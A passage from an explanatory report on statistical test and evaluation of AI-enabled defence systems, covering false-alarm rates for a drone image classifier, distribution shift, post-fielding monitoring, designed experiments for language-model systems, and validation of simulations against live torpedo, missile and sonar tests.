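| Images with vehicles | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The classifier performs equally well in both rows. A developmental test set with plenty of vehicles, which is the natural kind to build, would therefore badly mislead the soldiers about how often an alarm is correct. Overall accuracy doesn't help, because it is about 95 percent in both rows, and in the second row a program that always answered "no vehicle" would score 99 percent.

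Specificity would have to rise to about 99.8 percent to bring precision back to 82 percent when only 1 percent of images contain vehicles. Under the zero-failure formula for reliability, demonstrating that specificity with 95 percent confidence requires a test on about 1,500 independent images without vehicles, with no false alarms. Testers who concentrate on finding targets may not have planned for that many empty images.

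Vickers and colleagues at IDA advise looking beyond algorithm accuracy, which matters here because the soldiers would see five or six false alarms for every real one. The operational test should record what the soldiers do after an alarm, how long they take to confirm it, and whether they find the vehicles in time.

### Reweighting to different field mixes

Sparrow and colleagues objected to sampling because nobody knows the field distribution. A tester can partly address this problem by estimating performance separately in each condition, then calculating average performance for each of several plausible mixes of conditions.

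Suppose the classifier's accuracy is 0.95 in clear air and 0.70 in haze. If h is the share of images with haze, overall accuracy is 0.95(1 − h) + 0.70h, which is 0.925 with 10 percent haze and 0.825 with 50 percent. The classifier meets a requirement of 0.90 only if haze affects no more than a fifth of the images. That threshold is often more useful than any one average, because a commander may be able to judge whether haze in a region will exceed it without knowing the exact share.

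Reweighting works poorly if the test contains few images from a condition that turns out to be common. The table compares two ways to divide 200 independent test images and gives the standard error of the overall accuracy under each.

| Haze in the field | Overall accuracy | Standard error, 180 clear and 20 hazy images | Standard error, 100 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.925 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
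| 20% | 0.900 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0.825 | 0.052 | 0.025 |

Compared with an even split of hazy and clear images, a test with the expected 10 percent of hazy images does slightly better if the forecast is right and about twice as badly if half the images turn out hazy. An even split is therefore safer when the field mix is uncertain.

Reweighting can't account for a condition that nobody listed. If the drone goes to a snowy region and no test image contains snow, the tester has no snow result to weight more heavily and can only put bounds on overall accuracy. If unlisted conditions make up 10 percent of field images and accuracy on the rest is 0.925, overall accuracy could be from 0.83 to 0.93, and the 10 percent is itself a guess. Reweighting also assumes that accuracy within each listed condition stays the same. Thicker haze than the test included, or a new vehicle that looks like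 a civilian truck, breaks that assumption even though the field images get the same tags as the test images.

### Monitoring after fielding

Some of these surprises will appear only in use, so the tester should plan how the unit will notice them. The input is the easiest thing to monitor. Software can record the conditions of each flight and flag combinations that were absent from training, a use that Lanus and Freeman propose for their coverage measures. The software can't flag a change in a factor it doesn't record.

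Monitoring performance is harder because the unit rarely learns what the images actually contained. Soldiers discover false alarms by checking them, but nobody checks the images that the classifier passed over. The alarm rate alone doesn't show whether the classifier is missing vehicles. In the example with 20 percent vehicles, the classifier raises an alarm on 22 percent of images. That rate would fall to about 6 percent if vehicles became rare, or if they stayed common but the classifier began to miss nine in ten of them. The only way to distinguish these cases is for a person to review a random sample of images, including those without alarms.

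Updates can also make a component worse. Haugh and colleagues call for periodic regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check for this, and for models that predict how a system that learns in the field might change. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found significant research on testing machine learning models as standalone components, but little on testing them inside a larger system or after deployment.

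### The data-fusion test and the Pentagon's guidebook

IDA's most concrete public proposal for an operational test of AI concerns software that combines and analyzes data from several sources. *Operational T&E of AI-Supported Data Integration, Fusion, and Analysis Systems* (Miller, Ausman and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypothetical system to show how existing and new test methods would fit together, so it provides no evidence that the plan finds faults in a real product. The plan is still a better model for the drone test than testing on a larger set of stored images, because it starts from the whole system in operational use.

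The 2025 guidebook is broader and mainly addresses government developmental testers. It concentrates on machine learning and sets aside AI that follows rules written by people, which it treats as "just software". It urges testers to get involved early and to check that each requirement is testable. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a stated property. A proof that the drone can never release a weapon while its operator's link is down would replace many test flights. Haugh and colleagues had earlier cautioned that these methods handle only systems of limited size, and that any change to the software may invalidate the proof.

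The guidebook also has a section on the test framework of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which has four focus areas and covers how people and AI work together. IDA's visible part in this is indirect. Jordan and Sparrow gave a webinar on the guidebook, and people who want to help with later editions can write to an IDA address. The work seems to have continued after that year's cuts to the test office. The agenda for ITEA's *AI in Test & Evaluation Forum* in March 2026 lists Jordan as moderator of a session on practical strategies for testing AI-enabled systems.

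The guidebook is useful for distribution shift because it treats data as something to test in its own right. In their summary of it, Jordan and Sparrow list coverage and representativeness among the data qualities that matter for certification. They also told their audience that evaluation will have to extend "beyond executed test conditions". That is the right aim, but testers still have to choose the statistics.

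### Designed experiments for language models

The guidebook's first edition leaves generative AI for later. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) suggests how testers might begin testing it. Karen O'Brien works at Modern Technology Solutions, not at IDA, but her approach is recognizably design of experiments.

Her main example is a system that answers questions from a fixed collection of documents. The factors include the user's experience, the wording of the question, the difficulty of the task, and the format and reliability of the documents. Many of these factors suit paired tests. For example, the tester asks the same question with and without a typing error, or asks for a fact in both directions. The second test matters because research from 2023 found that a model trained on "A is B" may fail when asked about B. Testers would need to check whether newer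 models still have that fault.

O'Brien also wants the test to include enough questions for which the agreeable answer is wrong. Some should contain a false claim for the system to correct, and others should ask for information that the documents don't contain, so that the right response is "I don't know". Testers can check consistency by repeating a question, or by asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer to see whether the system abandons it. The wording of a good summary can vary without harm, but switching between acceptable and unacceptable answers is harmful.

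As with the drone flights, asking 20 questions ten times each does not give 200 independent trials, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Repeating a question measures how consistently the system answers it, but new questions are needed to learn how widely the system works. Scoring adds more noise, since experts may disagree about whether an answer is satisfactory.

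The paper surveys test ideas and reports no trial of its own. O'Brien acknowledges that even a simple system has too many factors to test, so someone has to choose among them according to the mission. She recommends keeping the system unchanged during a test and repeating the experiment after each update, with a sample large enough to compare versions. A team that uses a commercial model through an outside supplier would first have to make sure the supplier doesn't change the model during a test.

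## Using simulation alongside live tests

Some conditions that a test should cover are too expensive or dangerous to stage. McGinnity (2016), in the IDA briefing *The Importance of M&S in Operational Testing*, gives these reasons to simulate: torpedo shots at sea are expensive, testers cannot fire live missiles at a crewed helicopter to test its jammer, and safety rules limit how the Navy can test a warship's defenses against a raid of anti-ship missiles. McGinnity and Freeman (2015), in *Statistical Design and Validation of Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Tools*, add that testers often lack realistic copies of enemy weapons. Simulation can only supplement live testing, because federal law requires live data in every operational test.

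Testers also need to validate a simulation separately for each use. A simulation that reproduces the drone's flight well enough to test its autopilot may still draw trees too crudely to test the classifier. McGinnity says that approval for developmental testing doesn't make a simulation fit for operational testing, though this is commonly believed, and warns against trusting a simulation outside the conditions in which testers have compared it with live data. If there isn't enough live data for that comparison, testers should leave the simulation out, collect more data, or state which conditions remain unvalidated.

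IDA's validation handbook, *Handbook on Statistical Design and Analysis* (Wojton, Avery et al., 2019), covers how to compare a simulation with live data, test how sensitive its outputs are to its inputs, and measure uncertainty. The Department of Defense's own *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) covers many of the same techniques.

### Spreading out the simulated runs

Live runs are scarce, so their designs focus on estimating a few effects. Simulations can usually be run often enough to look for unexpected behavior in small regions of the operational space as well. IDA therefore recommends space-filling designs for them, which scatter runs across the whole space (Miller, 2023, *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation*).

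Most of these designs start from a Latin hypercube. For 100 runs, the tester divides each factor's range into 100 equal slices and places them so that every slice of every factor contains exactly one run. Runs along a diagonal line would satisfy this rule but cover the space poorly, so software looks for a Latin hypercube whose closest runs are as far apart as possible. If some combinations of factor values are impossible, a "fast flexible filling" design can leave them out.

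IDA demonstrated the method with simulated paper airplanes. The 300 runs varied the speed and angle of the throw and used three ways of folding the paper. Across these factors, the distance flown had ridges and several separate peaks, which a typical live-test design would miss.

The tester then fits an emulator, a statistical formula that predicts the simulation's output at settings nobody has run. If the simulation always gives the same continuous output for the same settings, IDA recommends a Gaussian process, which passes through the known outputs and gives a margin of error for its predictions between them. For outputs with a random element, IDA prefers a generalized additive model, which is easier to interpret because it adds up a smooth curve for each factor. The IDA team also made two extra sets of runs, one to help choose an emulator and one for a final check.

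An emulator is useful before any live runs. Implausible predictions are a sign that developers need to fix something, and steep changes in the predictions suggest where to do live runs. If the drone's predicted find rate drops sharply between 300 and 350 meters, the unit should fly several live sorties in that range, since a small error in the simulation could change the predicted rate a lot.

In a 2024 paper in the Test Science Research Document Library, Curtis Miller and Kelly Duffy recommend choosing the number of success-or-failure runs by the margin of error of the result. At 95 percent confidence, the standard formula for a margin m is

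n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/m²,

where p is the success rate. The worst case is p = 0.5, for which a margin of 5 percentage points takes 385 runs. If the tester is confident that p is about 0.9, 139 runs are enough. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

This margin covers only the simulation's own randomness. Ten thousand runs of a simulation that models haze badly give a precise but wrong answer. For each condition, the report should therefore also state the emulator's error and the gap between simulated and live results.

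### Comparing simulated and live results

The average difference between live and simulated results can hide large errors. McGinnity gives an invented example with four pairs of results: 15 and 9, 12 and 15, 6 and 12, and 9 and 6. The differences are 6, −3, −6 and 3, which average zero even though the simulation is wrong every time.

Regression avoids this problem by keeping the conditions in the analysis. The tester pools all the runs and fits

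y = β₀ + β₁S + β₂x + β₃Sx + noise,

where x is a factor such as altitude and S is 1 for a live run and 0 for a simulated one. β₁ is the gap between live and simulated results when x is zero, and β₃ measures how the gap changes with x. IDA (2015) developed a statistical comparison for a Navy test bed that simulates ship defense, where testers have only a few live events. McGinnity considers the regression suitable for that test bed and for other cases where both live and simulated data are very limited.

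When testers have many simulated runs, they can instead check whether each live result falls within the range the emulator predicts for that test's conditions. If most of the results outside the range come from tests in forest, the simulation probably models trees incorrectly.

Metts and Miller (2023), in *Development of Wald-Type and Score-Type Statistical Tests*, fit separate models to the live and simulated data. For hits and misses they use logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds of a hit is a weighted sum of the factors. Let b_S and b_L be the estimated weights from the simulated and live data, and let V be the sum of their covariance matrices, which measure the uncertainty of the estimates. The test statistic is

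W = (b_S − b_L)ᵀ V⁻¹ (b_S − b_L).

If both data sets come from the same process and the samples are large, W has roughly a chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as there are weights compared. A large W is evidence that the simulation does not match the live tests.

The test needs large samples to work reliably. In their computer trials, Metts and Miller set every weight to 0.1 in the simulation and 0.2 in the live process. With 60 live and 90 simulated runs, the test detected the difference only 10 to 12 percent of the time, barely more than its intended false-alarm rate of 10 percent. With 400 live and 600 simulated runs, it detected the difference 98 percent of the time. Metts and Miller call this difference small, but on the scales they give, it can mean a hit rate of 75 percent in the simulation and 90 percent in reality. A variant that pools the two data sets detected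 the difference 43 percent of the time with the smaller samples. However, in another trial, where live results varied more than simulated ones, the variant raised false alarms about 32 percent of the time, even with large samples.

Many live runs produce more data than a hit or a miss. Functional data analysis treats a whole radar track as one observation, so testers can compare the shapes of live and simulated tracks. Miller previewed the method for IDA in 2024 as a way to use more of the data and detect more differences. The method also discourages testers from counting every reading as a separate trial. Avery (2018) makes a similar point in *Comparing M&S Output to Live Test Data* about a test in which five missiles, with three to six targets each, provide 24 data points. Results from the same missile are not independent, and neither are images from the same drone flight.

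### When the test finds no difference

Suppose a simulation predicts a 90 percent hit rate and 9 of 12 live shots hit. This example is not IDA's, but 12 is a realistic number of shots. According to DOT&E, the services had fired 12 AIM-9X Block II air-to-air missiles when deficiencies interrupted that weapon's operational test in 2013.

If the predicted hit rate of 90 percent is right, the chance of 9 or fewer hits in 12 shots is 11 percent. A one-sided test at 5 percent significance rejects the simulation only at 8 hits or fewer, so the simulation passes with 9. But 9 hits in 12 are three times as likely at a true rate of 75 percent as at 90 percent. If the true rate were 75 percent, the test would reject the simulation only about 35 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 40 shots.

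McGinnity observes that such tests reverse the usual burden of proof, since testers assume a good match and need evidence to disprove it. A program can therefore improve a bad simulation's chance of passing by firing fewer shots. A fairer test would set the largest tolerable error beforehand and require the live data to rule out anything larger. If the tolerable error is 10 points, the live data have to show a hit rate of at least 80 percent. By the zero-failure formula for reliability, 12 hits in 12 shots would demonstrate a hit rate of only 78 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the program would need at least 14 shots, all of them hits.

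### A torpedo facility and an air-to-air missile

The Navy's older Weapons Analysis Facility connected torpedo guidance hardware to a simulated ocean. It lacked the computing power to reproduce ocean conditions fully, but according to McGinnity, testers could still vary dozens of factors, find the ones that mattered most and plan the live shots around them. A simulation can help plan a test even if its predictions aren't accurate enough to count as results.

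The Navy wants to use the Environment Centric Weapons Analysis Facility to predict how well torpedoes work. DOT&E reported that the Navy fielded a new software version of the MK 48 torpedo in May 2019 without finishing its operational test, and that simulated runs for that version began in June. The Navy also collected data from 115 live firings against real submarines and ships, according to DOT&E's *MK 48 Torpedo Modifications*. The simulated runs supplement these firings and add data on enemy submarines.

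Metts and Miller developed their test for this facility. The simulated data covered two software versions, but the live data covered only the newer one. Discarding the older version's runs would have wasted much of the data, so they adjusted the simulation's fitted model to describe the newer version alone. A favorable result could therefore justify using the facility only for that version. They published the method without a conclusion about the facility. Their trials with 60 and 400 live runs suggest that a test with 115 firings could easily miss a difference of the size they studied.

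Testing of the first AIM-9X missile relied on simulation from the start. The program planned to validate its simulation with 25 guided live shots, whereas testers had fired 166 to assess an earlier missile, AMRAAM. IDA's *AIM-9X*, an early account of the program, explains how analysts could learn something from a single live shot in each condition. They ran the simulation repeatedly with the same starting conditions, which produced a cloud of points where the missile might pass the target. They calculated a tail probability p, the probability that a simulated shot would land in a less likely part of the cloud than the live one. In IDA's illustration, p is 0.069, so only about 7 percent of simulated shots would be more unusual than the live one.

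If the simulation is right, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Fisher's method combines the values from N shots into

X = −2 Σ ln p,

which then follows a chi-squared distribution with 2N degrees of freedom. A few very small values of p make X large and count against the simulation.

After 13 shots, IDA found no gross deficiencies in the simulation, though the values of p tended slightly toward the low end. The data were preliminary, and IDA belonged to the team that had agreed on the method. The test was also fairly weak. With 13 shots, it rejects the simulation at 5 percent significance when X exceeds 38.9. If the simulated cloud were circular and normally distributed, and real shots scattered 25 percent more widely, the test would detect the difference only about half the time with 13 shots and about three-quarters of the time with 25.

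DOT&E's *AIM-9X Block II Sidewinder* (2024) warns that upcoming live tests of newer versions of the missile may have few or no full-scale target aircraft, and that no stand-ins exist for many modern threats. This shortage makes the simulation more important, but it also leaves testers without the data they need to validate it.

### Replaying sonar recordings

When testers have recordings of real events, they can replay them instead of running a simulation. US submarines can record the raw signals from their sonar arrays, so a laboratory can play the same encounter through two versions of the software that processes the signals. *Assessing Submarine Sonar Performance Using Statistically Designed Tests* (Khoury, Clutter and Lillard, 2015) reports that a decade of tests at sea had not shown a significant improvement between versions, partly because no single event compared two versions.

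The three IDA researchers describe a laboratory test of 120 runs. In each run, one Navy operator watched one recording and reported when he had found a submarine. Some recordings contained no submarine, to check for false alarms. IDA varied the software version, the type and loudness of the submarine, and the sonar array, and recorded each operator's proficiency. Because switching versions took about 12 hours, IDA used a split-plot design to limit the number of switches.

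The newer version cut the median detection time by 46 percent. The published coefficient implies an 80 percent interval of roughly 30 to 58 percent, so detection clearly got faster, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Khoury and colleagues found no interaction between the software version and the other factors, and concluded that the improvement was the same for every kind of target. That conclusion is weaker, because a test of this size could miss a moderate interaction. They had only three data points from the older version for one combination of conditions.

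The Navy tested the next version with 60 recordings of foreign submarines and 20 operators, and again found faster detection. DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial Off-the-Shelf Insertion*, from fiscal 2017, cautions that this test cannot be used to quantify the benefit in combat, because neither submarine in a recording can maneuver in response to what the operator finds. A four-day test at sea showed no loss of performance, but conditions differed too much from the previous version's sea test for DOT&E to judge whether the new version was better.

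DOT&E later recommended that the Navy keep using laboratory comparisons to supplement sea tests. For a while, though, laboratory results can be the only evidence. DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* (2022) reports that in 2022 the Navy partly completed a laboratory test of two further versions but did no testing at sea.

### Replayed and synthetic images for machine learning

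Replay suits machine learning because a new version of a classifier can process old footage quickly. Suppose two versions classify the same 400 independent images. The old version gets 344 right (86 percent) and the new one 360 (90 percent). Only the new version is right on 26 images, and only the old one is right on 10. The difference of 4 percentage points is about 2.7 standard errors. If the tester had given each version its own 400 images, the same difference would be only 1.7 standard errors, because some of it could come from one set being easier.

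The sonar test's main limitation applies here too. Soldiers with a better classifier might steer the drone toward a suspicious shape, but a recorded flight can't change course. Replay can therefore show which version classifies images better, but not how much sooner the unit would find a vehicle. Developers also have to keep the recordings out of the new version's training data.

Recordings contain only what a camera has already captured, so testers may need synthetic images to test the drone over snow or against a vehicle that only an enemy owns. These images can differ from photographs in ways that people overlook, such as the sharpness of edges or the pattern of sensor noise. If the classifier responds to such differences, its score on synthetic images could be too high or too low.

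Testers can measure this effect by creating synthetic copies of real scenes and fitting the regression with a live-or-simulated term. If the classifier finds 95 percent of desert vehicles in both kinds of image, but 90 percent of forest vehicles in synthetic images and 70 percent in photographs, the interaction between image source and terrain shows that the synthetic forest is unreliable. Emulators usually assume that nearby settings give similar results, so testers should average over many synthetic scenes at each setting and use the held-out runs to check whether the averages still jump between nearby settings.

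*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining evidence of different fidelity, meaning how accurately the evidence represents the system and its surroundings. The proposal did not come from IDA. Its example is software that finds and tracks people and vehicles in drone video. The researchers lower the fidelity by blurring the video or using a drone with a weaker camera, and they compare the software's performance on video-game scenes and combat footage. A map of the errors in one test shows that most are near the edges of the picture. A contractor could share such a map without handing over its raw data.

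Seif and colleagues want testers to document the fidelity of each source, measure how the sources differ, and work out how those differences affect performance. Combining the results is the hardest step. Fields such as materials design have methods for this, but the methods still need to be adapted to AI, and the paper doesn't test a combined estimate.

A simple calculation, not theirs, shows how much synthetic images could contribute. Suppose that a tester has 100 independent photographs, a synthetic copy of each, and 5,000 more synthetic images with the same mix of scenes. The tester measures accuracy on the 5,000 images, then corrects it by the average difference between photographs and copies in the 100 pairs. The standard error of the corrected estimate is about

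√(σ_S²/5,000 + σ_D²/100),

where σ_S is the standard deviation of results on synthetic images and σ_D that of the differences within pairs.

If the classifier is right on 82 of the photographs, the photographs alone give a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. If it is right on one image and wrong on the other in 13 of the pairs, adding the 5,000 synthetic images reduces the standard error only to about 3.6 points. With only 3 such pairs, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, which would take about 450 photographs without the synthetic images. Once testers have thousands of synthetic images, making them more realistic helps far more than adding more. Retraining can change which flaws in the synthetic images affect the classifier, so testers need to repeat the paired comparison for each new version.
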